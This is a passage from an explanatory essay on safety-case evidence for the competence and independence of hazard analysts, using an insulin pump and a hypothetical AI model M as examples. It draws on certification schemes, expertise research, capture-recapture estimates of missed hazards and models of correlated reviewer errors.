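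The 2010 edition also requires hazard analysis to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions, so a team that follows it needs someone who understands attackers. A developer of M would be applying the standard by analogy, because IEC wrote it for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as an emergency shutdown, and a general-purpose AI model ordinarily isn't one. The standard also doesn't apply to medical equipment that complies with IEC 60601, which would exclude many insulin pumps.

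### Comparing certificates

Functional safety has several international credentials, and Generowicz compares the requirements for them as they stood in 2013.

| Credential | What a candidate had to do |
|---|---|
| Certified Functional Safety Expert (CFSE) | Have relevant experience and score at least 80% in an exam with a reputation for difficulty |
| Certified Functional Safety Professional (CFSP) | Have relevant experience and pass an exam aimed at people who carry out safety work without leading it |
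| FS Engineer (TÜV Rheinland) | Have an engineering degree or equivalent and three years in functional safety, then pass an exam after a course of about three days |
| FS Expert (TÜV Rheinland) | Have ten years in functional safety, document career achievements, and write a complete FS Engineer course with its exam |
| ISA84 SIS Expert (International Society of Automation) | Complete three courses of two to four days, each with a multiple-choice exam |

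The FS Expert credential requires the most, including a substantial piece of work, but that work is a training course. It is good evidence that the holder understands the standards well enough to teach them. Generowicz answers "none of them" to the question of which of the five credentials best measures competence.

His reason is that examiners can test only some abilities. They can find out whether a candidate understands the standards and can calculate failure probabilities. They can't practicably find out whether the candidate works well in a team, draws out complete requirements from other people, or sees how a design change affects safety. Hazard identification is on neither of his lists, but the abilities nearest to it, such as drawing out requirements, are among those that an exam can't practicably test.

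The International Society of Automation makes a related distinction between certificate and certification programmes. A certificate programme shows that someone mastered a course. A certification programme starts from an analysis of a job and requires candidates to demonstrate the skills for it, beyond what they learned in class. Certification in this sense is better evidence, provided that the job analysed is the one the safety case depends on.

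### What other evidence shows, and how it ages

Most competence files contain more than certificates. The usual items differ in what they can establish and in how long they stay useful.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV | Which systems and roles someone has worked on | What they personally did, and how well | Recent entries can hide the fact that the relevant work is old |
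| Certificate | Knowledge of a syllabus on the day of the exam | Whether they can apply it to a real system | Loses value as technology and standards change |
| Training record | What someone was taught | What they remember and use | Quickly, unless practice follows |
| Supervised practice | That they did the real task while a competent person watched | How much the supervisor contributed | Slowly while they keep doing similar work |
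| Interview | How they reason, and whether they know their limits | Whether they act as they talk | A snapshot, but cheap to repeat |
| Peer assessment | Habits and conduct over months or years | Friendship, rivalry and shared blind spots | Stays current while the peers still work together |
| Work sample | The quality of an actual analysis | Whether it is typical, and who helped | Holds its value while new systems resemble the old one |

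HSE advises employers to make their own assessment of competence rather than accept a certificate in its place, though a certificate can reduce the work involved. It asks whether the test came straight after the training and so measured short-term memory, whether the assessor looked at real experience and behaviour, and how closely the setting matched the work that the person will now do. These questions apply equally to other evidence.

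HSE also gives an example of an assessment record, in which an imaginary programmer, John Smith, is being considered for work on shutdown systems in chemical plants. He presents a design specification that he wrote for a control system in a car plant, identifies the design constraints that mattered, and shows how his design followed company procedures. The assessor records him as an experienced software designer with no specific expertise in shutdown systems. This description is much more useful than "competent", because a manager can see what Smith has shown he can do and where he would need help.

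A hazard analyst could offer a similar work sample, such as a past hazard list with a record of the system's later incidents. This would show what the analyst missed as well as what they found. Few analysts are likely to have one they can share, since companies tend to keep such records private.

Evidence of competence goes out of date for two reasons. People forget, and Human Factors 101's *Competence* gives emergency procedures as an example of a skill that declines without regular use. Systems also change, which can make evidence irrelevant even if it is still true. HSE's answer to both is to give every assessment a period of validity and to reassess people before it ends. *SC40*, from the British research body STFC, requires designers of safety systems to renew their functional safety training at least every five years. That may well be often enough for machinery interlocks, but five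 years would be far too long for an analyst of frontier AI models, since someone who last trained in late 2021 would have done so before ChatGPT was released.

### Experts from nearby fields, new technologies and incomplete teams

An engineer may be competent to write software for a vehicle's engine but know nothing about how a computer-controlled suspension fails. HSE would not consider this engineer fully competent to write suspension software until they had learned about those failures, even though both jobs are in the same industry. By contrast, the skill of wiring from a diagram transfers almost completely from one workplace to another.

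The definition works well here if the task is specified narrowly enough. A specialist in network intrusion who joins M's team may be fully competent to judge what an attacker could do with a given capability, without knowing whether M has capabilities that its tests failed to bring out. A safety case can claim that the specialist is competent to make the first judgment and leave the second to somebody else. An outsider is also worth including because they may question things that insiders take for granted, but that doesn't justify counting them as an insider.

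Competence is harder to show when a technology is too new for anyone to have a record with it. Under two of IEC's factors, the newer the design, the more rigorous the assessment of competence should be, and the higher the competence required, the more closely past experience should fit the duties. These are difficult to satisfy together because nobody's experience closely fits a really new system. HSE's definition is also hard to apply, because it refers to a "recognised" standard, and a new field may not have one.

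Parts of the work of analysing such a system will still be familiar. A team can be demonstrably good at running hazard meetings, testing language models, or analysing M's predecessor. The developer can claim competence at those tasks, with evidence for each, and record the unfamiliar remainder as an assurance deficit. In doing so, the developer must admit in writing that part of the analysis relies on people who have not been shown to be competent at it.

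A team can also be incompetent when all its members are competent. Personnel files can show that each member is good at what they do, but the team also needs someone with each skill that the analysis requires. HSE and the ISA Working Group both tell organisations to consider the competence of the team as a whole. Having every skill on the team is only a minimum, because the member with the crucial skill also has to attend the right meeting and be listened to.

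The more serious problem is that writing down N requires a rough idea of the hazards. If nobody at the pump company expects patients to confuse two strengths of insulin, nobody will think to invite a diabetes nurse, the person most likely to have raised that possibility. The list of required skills may therefore be incomplete, and its gaps are closely tied to those in the hazard list. HSE recommends testing criteria with a pilot study, benchmarking or independent review. Comparing them with past incidents would also help, by showing which kinds of knowledge would have been needed to foresee what went wrong.

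### An analyst who relies on an AI assistant

Suppose that an analyst asks an AI assistant for a draft hazard list and then reviews it. The analyst's CV is excellent, but much of the search was done by something that isn't on the CV. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, addresses this situation, mainly with robots and other physical systems in mind, and starts by dividing competence in safety engineering into five dimensions:

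- **Domain knowledge:** how the system works and how failures spread through it.
- **Standards expertise:** the applicable standards and approval processes.
- **Operational experience:** how systems actually fail, learned from incidents and from fixing systems in use.
- **Contextual understanding:** how the same failure can be trivial in one setting and deadly in another.
- **Judgement:** a sense of severity and likelihood that comes from comparing past predictions with outcomes.

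An unexpected arm movement by a robot, for example, is minor in a supervised factory cell but critical in the home of somebody with dementia. Siddique argues that no single score can capture all this, because the right answer depends on context, experts legitimately disagree, and nobody can verify before deployment that an analysis found everything. Few people are strong in all five dimensions, so a team has to combine people with different strengths.

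The list usefully supplements the IET framework, especially on operational experience, which certificates barely cover. However, it has no dimension for behaviour, so someone could score highly on all five dimensions and still say nothing when a manager dismisses a hazard.

Siddique's main argument is that a draft from an AI system can narrow what the reviewer thinks of. The reviewer adopts the draft's categories, spends most of the time checking what is there, and doubts any hazard that the AI did not list. Meanwhile managers see how fast the draft appeared and shorten the schedule. Siddique calls the combined effect the competence shadow. For one reviewer, the expected share of safety issues found is

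Q = q_AI + (1 − q_AI) × a × γ × q_h.

Here q_AI is the share of issues the AI finds, q_h is the share the analyst would find alone, γ is the fraction of normal time that remains, and a is the fraction of the analyst's ability that remains after the first three effects. Siddique sets a at 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168 and γ at 0.6. If the AI finds 65% of the issues and the analyst alone would find 85%, the two together find 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85, or about 68%, which is less than the analyst would find without the AI.

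Other ways of working do better in Siddique's model. If the analyst finishes a list and then asks the AI what is missing, the expected share is about 90%. If people and the AI work separately and a lead analyst merges the results, it is about 88%. If the AI only formats documents and checks them against standards, it is about 84%.

Nobody has tested any of this on hazard analysis. Siddique says the parameters are illustrative and calls for controlled studies to measure them. Related evidence includes a field experiment with 758 consultants, cited by Siddique, in which AI assistance reduced performance by 19 percentage points on tasks outside the AI's abilities. That makes the shadow plausible but doesn't show how large it is for safety engineers.

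The 88% and the figure for reviewing a draft are not directly comparable, because the first assumes three human analysts plus the AI and the second assumes one reviewer. With one human and the AI working separately, Siddique's formula gives about 84%, slightly below the 85% for an analyst working alone. Siddique states that reviewing a draft is harmless once the AI finds 74% of the issues, but the paper's formula gives a threshold of about 84%. The formulas also treat each party's competence as a single number, leaving out the five dimensions.

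The result depends heavily on what share of the issues the analyst would find unaided. If that share is only 60%, the same formula gives about 67% for reviewing the AI's draft, so the assistant helps. Whether the shadow is a danger or an acceptable drawback therefore depends on how many hazards competent people actually find.

The definition of competence can cover analysts who work with an AI assistant if the setting includes the assistant and the order of work. Evidence that someone analyses hazards well in one setting, such as working unaided, does not show that they do so in another, such as starting from an AI draft. Siddique suggests that assessors ask how the analyst and the AI divided the work, whether the AI was good enough for that arrangement, and how many of the listed hazards came from the AI with only light human editing. Assessors can't answer these questions from the finished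 list, since a careful analysis and a lightly edited draft can look identical. They could answer most of them from a dated copy of the list that the analysts wrote before they opened the assistant.

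## Whether qualified people find more of the hazards

Siddique's comparison of working methods depended on how many hazards a competent analyst finds unaided. The argument that good analysts will produce a complete list also depends on this, because its third premise is that people equipped in this way usually find the hazards that matter. The shares used so far, 95% in one illustration and 85% in another, were assumptions. The real share is hard to measure because somebody has to know which hazards there were to find.

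The ideal experiment would have analysts with different amounts of training and experience examine the same system, then count the hazards each one found against a known reference list. Each of the studies below comes close to this in some respect.

### Measured shares in construction and defence

Building contractors in Britain write method statements, which describe how a crew will do a job safely. *Safety Hazard Identification on Construction Projects*, published in 2006, compared method statements from three projects with the hazards that the writers should have identified "based upon current knowledge". The highest share identified was 89.9% on a nuclear project, 72.8% on a railway project, and 66.5% on a project that combined railway work with general construction. As expected from the earlier multiplication, few method statements were complete, with at most 6.7% including every hazard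 they should have.

The reference list contained only known hazards, so the true shares were probably lower. The nuclear project did best, perhaps because its writers were better trained, but stricter rules and more checking would have the same effect. Three projects are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) summarises work by the safety researcher Suokas that provides some evidence on the effect of experience. Suokas mostly had several teams use different techniques, and checked the results against accident data. Teams using HAZOP identified 71% of the hazards that appeared in accident reports. Competence and experience could affect an analysis, though not always in the expected direction. In one case, the most experienced practitioner found the fewest hazards. This case shows that the number of hazards someone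 will list can't be predicted from their qualifications and experience alone, but it can't show that experience makes people worse at finding hazards. An experienced practitioner may also leave out hazards that seem trivial, so a shorter list isn't necessarily worse.

Caseley and colleagues' own case is closer to a test of the personnel claim. Two companies were competing for a Ministry of Defence contract to supply equipment for a mobile land platform, and each drew up a hazard log. They worked from the same user requirements and safety standard, and both used HAZOP, checklists and experience of similar projects. On three tasks related to hazard identification, one spent 344 hours and the other 350. After both companies had supplied full CVs and work histories, a Ministry assessor judged their principal safety engineers to be at least at the level of a safety practitioner. Either company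 could truthfully have claimed in a safety case that competent people had analysed its design.

Halfway through the assessment phase, one log held 46 hazards and the other 40, with only 22 in common. Each team had therefore not listed about half of the hazards the other had found. These included ordinary hazards such as excessive vibration, which appeared in only one log, and inadequate ventilation, which appeared only in the other. Caseley and colleagues attribute part of the mismatch to differences between the two designs, since a hazard of one company's equipment may not be a hazard of its rival's.

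By the end of the phase the logs held 40 and 41 hazards, with 35 in common. The key analysts had stayed throughout, so their CVs were practically the same at both dates, but more work had been done and the designs were more mature. A different auditor also did the matching, without seeing the earlier results, which may account for some of the improvement. The case suggests that the second premise, about time and information, can matter more than the first, about ability, once a team has reached a reasonable standard. It included no less qualified team for comparison.

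The teams also disagreed about how severe some of the shared hazards were. They gave the same severity to 23 of the 35, but were one grade apart on seven, two grades apart on three, and three grades apart on two, the distance between "negligible" and "catastrophic". Differences between the designs explained most of the larger discrepancies, for example where one company used more toxic materials.

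### What it takes to learn from experience

Psychologists have a fairly well-developed account of when experience produces skill. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, and Gary Klein spent much of his studying firefighters and others who judge well under pressure. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, report that they expected to disagree about expert intuition and mostly did not. Both hold that two conditions are necessary for it:

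- The environment has to be regular, so that what people can observe is reliably connected to what happens next.
- People need enough chance to learn those regularities, through long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback.

Nurses in intensive care units for newborns met both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, using signs they could not at first describe. Experts on politics did not meet the first condition. In a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, their long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task being impossible. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise of this kind develops only under conditions that can be specified.

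Hazard analysis of an insulin pump probably meets the first condition, since tubes block and batteries run down in much the same way from one model to the next. But analysts get poor feedback. If an analyst lists a hazard and the engineers design it out, the analyst doesn't learn whether it would have caused an accident. If the analyst misses a hazard, it may take years to harm a patient, and the incident report may go to someone else. Until then, the analyst sees no accidents, whether the list was thorough or not.

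People can even learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was good at predicting which of his patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true. Although hazard analysts don't cause the accidents they predict, an analyst who dismisses a doubtful hazard and then sees three years pass without an accident gets a similar false confirmation.

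The same person may also be skilled at one part of a job and unskilled at another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable but much less good at noticing signs of fraud. A hazard analyst could likewise be excellent at tracing the consequences of a known failure, where calculations and tests quickly correct mistakes, but mediocre at thinking of failures that nobody has mentioned. Both the analyst and an observer would find it hard to see where the skill ended. Confidence is not much help, because it often depends on how consistent the available information is rather than how good it is. A team's sincere belief that it has found every hazard is thus weak evidence that it has.

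This may apply only partly to listing hazards, because Kahneman and Klein were writing about recognition. Something about the baby in front of her prompts the nurse's judgement, whereas an analyst looking for omissions has to think of something that may have left no sign in the design documents. The two conditions may therefore be necessary for skill at listing hazards but not sufficient. But analysts don't have to rely on intuition. In a method such as HAZOP, the team asks what would happen with more flow, less flow or no flow at every point, which creates prompts that the drawings lack. Kahneman and Klein recommend a similar method for plans, the premortem, in which team members imagine that a project has ended in disaster and take two minutes to write down why. The reasoning is that people produce more criticisms of a plan when told that its failure is certain.

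### Experts on the size of a risk

Most research on expert judgement in safety concerns estimates of likelihood, which experts make after the hazards have been listed. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander (2017) reviewed this research and research on forecasting from other fields to find out when such estimates should be believed.

An "expert" can mean someone whose judgement gets extra weight because of their qualifications and experience, or someone who makes unusually accurate forecasts. A personnel claim in a safety case typically includes evidence that staff are experts in the first sense, to support the conclusion that they are experts in the second.

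Rae and Alexander consider whether experts might do better than other people because they have more information, understand the causes at work, or are good at forecasting in general. They find little support for the idea that information gives experts an advantage in judging major accidents, because these are too rare for anyone to have seen enough of them. Even insurance underwriters, tested on the mortality risks they dealt with at work, did only slightly better than lay people. Rae and Alexander also cite a review of eight comparisons of expert and lay judgements of risk, none of which showed which group was more accurate. They find a stronger case for an advantage from understanding causes, and think it plausible that experts deserve special standing, "but only for well understood local causal mechanisms", such as how a loaded structure behaves.

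They know of no way to identify good forecasters except by past performance, and for rare disasters there isn't enough past performance to judge by.

This pessimism applies only partly to hazard lists. An engineer who understands how a damaged battery overheats can put "fire" on the list without knowing whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in ten million. Listing hazards takes the kind of knowledge that Rae and Alexander trust most, without relying on the numerical estimates they trust least, so their finding is compatible with experts being good at listing the hazards of familiar machinery. It gives much less reason for confidence about model M, whose behaviour doesn't follow from a few physical laws. Their point about feedback applies to both familiar machinery and model M.

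Rae and Alexander also describe a bias that probably affects lists as much as estimates. When a briefing covers operator error at length and mechanical failure briefly, experts tend to focus their answers on operator error, even though the lack of detail about mechanical failure should only make them less certain. Rae and Alexander suggest letting experts seek out information themselves. If a developer gives M's analysts a thick file on cyberattacks and one page on everything else, the analysts will probably list mostly cyberattacks.

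One of their remedies doesn't transfer to finding hazards. They recommend taking a simple average of several experts' numerical estimates, because errors in opposite directions offset each other. If two people guess that a jar of 250 marbles holds 240 and 270, they are wrong by 10 and 20, but their average is wrong by only 5. An omitted hazard has no opposite error to offset it. The nearest equivalent to averaging is to merge the experts' lists of hazards. The merged list is at least as long as the longest individual list, but it has more doubtful entries to review and still omits any hazard that everybody missed.

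### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

If only past performance identifies good judges, one answer is to create a record of performance for them. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method for doing this, usually called the Classical Model. Its uses include managing the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat and advising on civil aviation safety and the earthquake resistance of critical utilities (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2021).

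Experts answer the client's questions and a set of calibration questions from their own field. They don't know the answers to the calibration questions, but the people running the study do, or soon will. Each expert gives a range for each quantity instead of a single figure, and then receives two scores.

Statistical accuracy measures how plausible it is that the expert's stated probabilities were right. If an expert gives 90% ranges for ten quantities, about one true value should fall outside its range. If four do, the expert scores poorly, because someone whose ranges really were 90% ranges would do at least that badly only about 1.3% of the time. (The actual calculation is more elaborate.) The information score rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can be accurate by giving very wide ones, such as a minute to a century for the life of a pump. The method gives no weight to experts whose statistical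 accuracy falls below a threshold, and weights the others by the product of their two scores.

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared Cooke's weights with the simple average that Rae and Alexander favour, using 33 professionally commissioned studies from 2006 to March 2015. Each study had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions.

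| Comparison | Result for Cooke's weights |
|---|---|
| Tested on the same questions that set the weights | Better than equal weights in 32 of 33 studies |
| Weights set on 80% of the questions, tested on the rest | Better in 26 of 33 studies |
| Statistical accuracy in the second test | About 75% of the value for equal weights |
| Information in the second test | About double the value for equal weights |

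The second row is the fairer test, because a method should do well when tested against answers it has already used. If the two ways of weighting were equally good, the probability of a result of 26 or more out of 33 would be 0.001. But the advantage comes from narrower ranges, and the simple average had higher statistical accuracy, so someone who mainly fears overconfidence might reasonably still prefer it.

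Cooke is assessing a method he invented. Rae and Alexander describe an exchange in which Bolger and Rowe objected that calibration questions may reward skill at expressing probabilities more than knowledge of the subject, so a well-calibrated near-novice could outrank an overconfident specialist. Cooke replied that the weights are meant to reward calibration. The dispute was still going on 25 years after the method first appeared.

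Colson and Cooke report in *Expert Elicitation* that fewer than one-third of the individual experts in the 33 applications were statistically accurate. Clients such as the British government and the European Commission commissioned these studies, so the experts presumably looked well qualified. If most such experts can't give reliable ranges for quantities in their own field, a reviewer has reason to ask for a test of any expert skill that a safety case depends on.

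Cooke's scores are weak evidence of how well someone can list hazards. An engineer could give well-calibrated ranges for the failure rates of pump components and still never think of a patient loading double-strength insulin. But a developer can use the same procedure of testing people on a problem with a known answer before relying on them for one without. For hazard analysts, the problem could be an old system whose accidents are on record but unfamiliar to them, or a system in which somebody has planted hazards. The developer could also measure calibration more directly, by asking each team how many serious hazards it thinks it has missed and comparing the answers, over many projects, with the number found later.

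### Estimating what two teams both missed

Another approach is to check the analysts' output rather than their abilities. Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them and fish again. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace the method to an 1896 study of fish in Denmark's Limfjord and point out that it works for any search by two or more people for a finite number of items.

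Suppose team A lists 40 hazards, team B lists 30, and 24 appear on both lists. Team B found 24 of the 40 hazards on A's list, or 60%. If B also found 60% of all the hazards there are, then its 30 hazards are 60% of the total, and the total is 50. In general,

estimated total = (number on A's list × number on B's list) / number on both = 40 × 30 / 24 = 50.

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 hazards, so the estimate is that four remain.

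The result depends on how strictly the auditor matches the lists. In the Ministry of Defence case, one company listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate manuals where the other wrote only "human error". If a stricter auditor found 20 matches between A and B instead of 24, the two lists would contain 50 different hazards out of an estimated total of 60, leaving an estimated ten missed.

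A more serious problem is the assumption that because B found 60% of A's hazards, it found 60% of all the hazards. This holds only if B was as likely to find the hazards A missed as those A found, which is not the case when both teams lack the knowledge needed to find some hazards. Suppose the system has 70 hazards, and 20 of them require knowledge that neither team has. Team A finds 80% of the other 50, which is 40, and Team B finds 60% of them, which is 30. If they search independently, about 24 hazards will be on both lists. These numbers match the earlier example, so the formula again gives a total of 50 hazards, with four missing from both lists, when 24 are actually missing. Since the lists would look the same in either case, no calculation on them can distinguish the two.

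Hazards that are merely hard to find have a weaker effect in the same direction, because both teams tend to find the easy ones and the overlap grows. Caseley and colleagues give the example of a list of 30 hazards and a list of 20 that lies entirely within it. The formula gives a total of 30, which implies that the first team found every hazard, but the second team may have made only a cursory search and found the obvious ones. There is some evidence that experts tend to do well or badly on the same questions, at least numerical ones. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, found a modest dependence between experts in how close their central estimates were to the true values.

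The estimate can also be too high. If one team concentrates on electronics and the other on users, their findings will overlap very little, even if together they have found nearly all the hazards. Two teams with similar training and the same checklist are more likely to make the estimate too low, which is the dangerous error for a safety case.

Caseley and colleagues applied the formula to the two companies' hazard logs. At the midpoint they applied it twice, once with and once without some optional enhancements that the Ministry later dropped.

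| | Midpoint, with enhancements | Midpoint, without them | End of phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company 1 | 46 | 45 | 40 |
| Company 2 | 40 | 33 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 22 | 35 |
| Found by either | 64 | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 83.6 | 67.5 | 46.9 |
| Estimated number missed by both | 19.6 | 11.5 | 0.9 |

In the final figures, each company had found between 85% and 88% of the estimated total number of hazards, and Caseley and colleagues suggest that finding 85% or 86% may not be unreasonable early in a project. Siddique's assumed 85% was therefore a sensible guess. Multiplying as before, though, a team with an 85% chance of finding each hazard would find all of 20 hazards only about 4% of the time.

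The last figure in the table, less than one hazard missed by both teams, deserves more suspicion than the rest. Caseley and colleagues list the common standard, similar techniques and comparable staff as reasons for confidence in the comparison. These do make the comparison fair, but one would also expect them to give the two teams the same blind spots. A reviewer can trust a bad result from this check, such as the one at the midpoint, more than a good one, because many hazards on only one list are a good reason to keep looking, whatever the right estimate is.

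Software engineers have tested capture-recapture on documents with a known number of defects. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) used data from professionals at a NASA centre who had searched requirements documents for defects. One document, a 17-page specification for a cash machine, had 29 known defects. The method tended to underestimate the number of defects. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of it was accurate enough, and the underestimate could be substantial. There is no obvious reason to expect better results for hazards, which are harder to define and match than defects in a document.

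Briand and colleagues recommend a version called the jackknife when there are four or more inspectors. It allows some defects to be harder to find than others. In its simplest form, the estimate is the number of defects found plus (k − 1)/k times the number that only one of the k inspectors found. Teams A and B found 46 hazards, 22 of which are on only one list, so the estimate would be 46 + 22/2 = 57, with 11 missing instead of four. Two teams are too few to make that figure reliable, but the difference shows how much the estimate depends on assumptions about difficulty. The jackknife doesn't help with the 20 hazards that neither team could find, because they are on neither list.

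*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) estimates the combined chance of encountering any undiscovered defect, rather than the number of such defects, so common defects affect the estimate more than rare ones. The estimate is the number of defects seen exactly once, divided by the number of encounters observed. In simulations where the true value was known, the average estimate was never below it. After 25 encounters, the average was 0.293 and the true value was 0.277. For safety, an overestimate is better than an underestimate. But the estimate needs a sample of real use, which a meeting of analysts doesn't provide, and a rare defect adds little to it even if the consequences would be catastrophic. The method would suit monitoring M after release better than assessing a hazard list drawn up beforehand.

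## What independence means and what it adds

Two teams can search for hazards separately and still miss the same ones, which can cause capture-recapture to underestimate the number missed. A developer could truthfully call these teams independent because they searched separately. A developer who claims independence therefore has to state who is independent of whom, and in what respect.

IEEE 1012 is a standard for verification and validation, which means checking that engineers have built a system correctly and that it meets its users' needs. The standard distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. The last column of the table applies each kind to the people who analysed model M.

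| Respect | What it requires | Question about M's analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The checkers took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem | Did any of them help to train M or design its safeguards? |
| Managerial | The checkers belong to a separate organisation and choose what to examine and how | Could the manager who sets M's release date narrow the analysis? |
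| Financial | Someone other than the developer controls the budget for the checking | Who could cut their funding, or decline to hire them again? |

Analysts can have one kind of independence without the others. A researcher employed by M's developer may have had nothing to do with M but still report to the executive who wants to release it. An outside firm may choose its own methods but earn most of its income from the developer.

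The ISA Working Group describes assessors as separate from the people who design, develop or operate the system, but does not mention the customer's procurement staff, who may also want the system in service soon. In an undated defence contract on Contracts Finder, the British government's procurement site, an independent safety auditor works "under the direction and control" of the customer's safety manager. The auditor may have no ties to the supplier, but has little managerial independence from the customer. A manager can direct an auditor's tasks without dictating the findings, but can also choose tasks that keep the auditor away from a subject.

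People also use "independent" for three different facts about hazard analysis:

- **Someone other than the author checked the list.** A colleague at the next desk can do this, and will catch slips that the author no longer notices.
- **The analysts are not the developers.** This removes a motive to play down hazards that would delay or discredit their own design.
- **Two analysts do not share the same errors.** This is a statistical fact about what they find and miss, and an organisation chart can't show it.

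Each can be true without the others. The two companies that competed for the Ministry of Defence contract worked separately and at first listed many different hazards, but neither was independent of the developer, because each was analysing its own design. Two consultancies with no stake in M could still employ people who learned the subject from the same few papers and would overlook the same things.

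### The grades in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 grades independence by organisational distance. The grades apply to functional safety assessment, in which someone judges from the evidence whether the project has achieved the safety it needs.

| Grade | Who it is |
|---|---|
| Independent person | Someone separate from the activities under assessment, with no direct responsibility for them |
| Independent department | A department separate from those responsible for the activities |
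| Independent organisation | An organisation separate, in management and other resources, from those responsible for the activities |

For project stages that include hazard analysis, the minimum grade of independence depends on the worst possible consequence. An independent person is enough if the worst consequence is a minor injury, but an independent organisation is necessary if very many people could die. Between those extremes, the standard leaves some choice and favours the higher grade when the developer has little experience of similar designs, or when the design or technology is complex or new. By analogy, a developer whose hazard list for M included help with building weapons would need an independent organisation.

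However, the grades apply to the assessor, not to the people who wrote the hazard list. A developer could meet the highest grade with a list written entirely by its own engineers, as long as another organisation assessed it. "Independent people" in M's safety case might therefore refer only to the assessors. The grades also don't measure whether the assessor's errors resemble the engineers'.

### What a second reviewer adds

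Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of a system's hazards. If their errors are unrelated, the second reviewer misses 20% of what the first missed, so together they miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. Out of 20 serious hazards, one reviewer would miss four on average and the pair would miss 0.8. This improvement doesn't require either reviewer to become more competent.

Errors are seldom unrelated. If both reviewers miss a share p of the hazards and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

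share missed by both = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

With p at 0.2 and ρ at 0.5, the chance that both reviewers miss a hazard is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 12%. If the first reviewer has missed a hazard, the chance that the second also misses it is 60%, compared with 20% if their errors were unrelated. The pair now misses 2.4 of the 20 hazards on average, three times as many.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) uses the same arithmetic to combine different kinds of evidence for one claim. When two items of evidence are independent, it multiplies the doubts they leave. If testing leaves a 5% doubt that a program is free of unreachable code, and an analysis of the code leaves a 10% doubt, the combined doubt is 0.5%. When the items may overlap, the paper uses a bound that holds whatever the correlation is. The combined doubt is then no greater than the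 smaller of the two doubts, which is 5% in this example.

Under this bound, the two reviewers together miss at most 20% of the hazards, which is no better than one reviewer alone. A developer can't claim more than this without evidence about how the reviewers' errors are related. Showing that the reviewers work for separate employers is not enough to support the 4% figure.

Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend multiplying the result by one's confidence that the two items are diverse and independent. In their example that confidence is 90%, which lowers the overall figure from 99.5% to about 89.5%. This seems too low, since testing alone gave 95% and adding a second check can't make the first one worse. Counting the other 10% of cases at 95% instead of zero gives about 99%. They also suggest trying several assumptions about correlation to see whether the decision changes, which is more useful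 for hazard lists.

### Why separate reviewers miss the same hazards

Reviewers' errors can be related even if the reviewers never talk to each other. Suppose that half of the hazards are easy and nobody misses them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer misses 40% of those, so each still misses 20% overall. Two reviewers working separately will both miss 16% of the hard hazards (0.4 × 0.4). That is 8% of all hazards, twice the 4% that unrelated errors would give. Any hazard the first reviewer missed must be a hard one, so the second reviewer has a 40% chance of missing it too.

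Eckhardt and Lee proved the general result in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). They were studying systems that run several separately written versions of a program, in the hope that one version will be right where another is wrong. Applied to hazards, let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer misses a particular hazard. It is high for hard hazards and low for easy ones. For two reviewers who work separately,

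share missed by both = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

In the example, the average is 0.2 and the variance is 0.04, which gives 8% again. Variance can't be negative, so separate reviewers drawn from the same pool never do better on average than the multiplied figure, and they match it only if every hazard is equally hard to find.

There is good evidence of this effect in software. Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of one program, and ran each on a million test cases. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Missing a hazard is different from making a programming error, but hazards probably vary in difficulty at least as much as program inputs do.

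Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended the model to teams that work in deliberately different ways. What is hard for one team may then be easy for the other, so each needs its own θ:

share missed by both = (average of θ for A) × (average of θ for B) + covariance of the two.

Covariance, unlike variance, can be negative. Suppose that half of the hazards concern electronics and half concern patients. An engineer misses 10% of the electronic hazards and 30% of the others, and a diabetes nurse does the reverse. Each misses 20% overall, but together they miss only 3%, which is less than the 4% they would miss if their errors were unrelated. This is a strong reason to choose a second reviewer with different knowledge, even if someone with the same background as the first has a more impressive CV.

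Neither model helps with a hazard that nobody knows about. The last column of the next table assumes that a tenth of the hazards are of this kind and that each reviewer misses one in nine of the rest, so each reviewer again misses 20% overall.

| Number of reviewers | Missed by all, if errors are unrelated | Missed by all, if half the hazards are hard | Missed by all, if a tenth are beyond everyone |
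|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 8% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 3.2% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.5% | 10.0% |

In the last column, the second reviewer is well worth having, but the fifth is a waste of money. The only way to get below 10% is to add a person or method that can find what none of the existing reviewers could. A developer of M can't tell which column applies from knowing which organisations the reviewers belong to.

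### The Nimrod safety case

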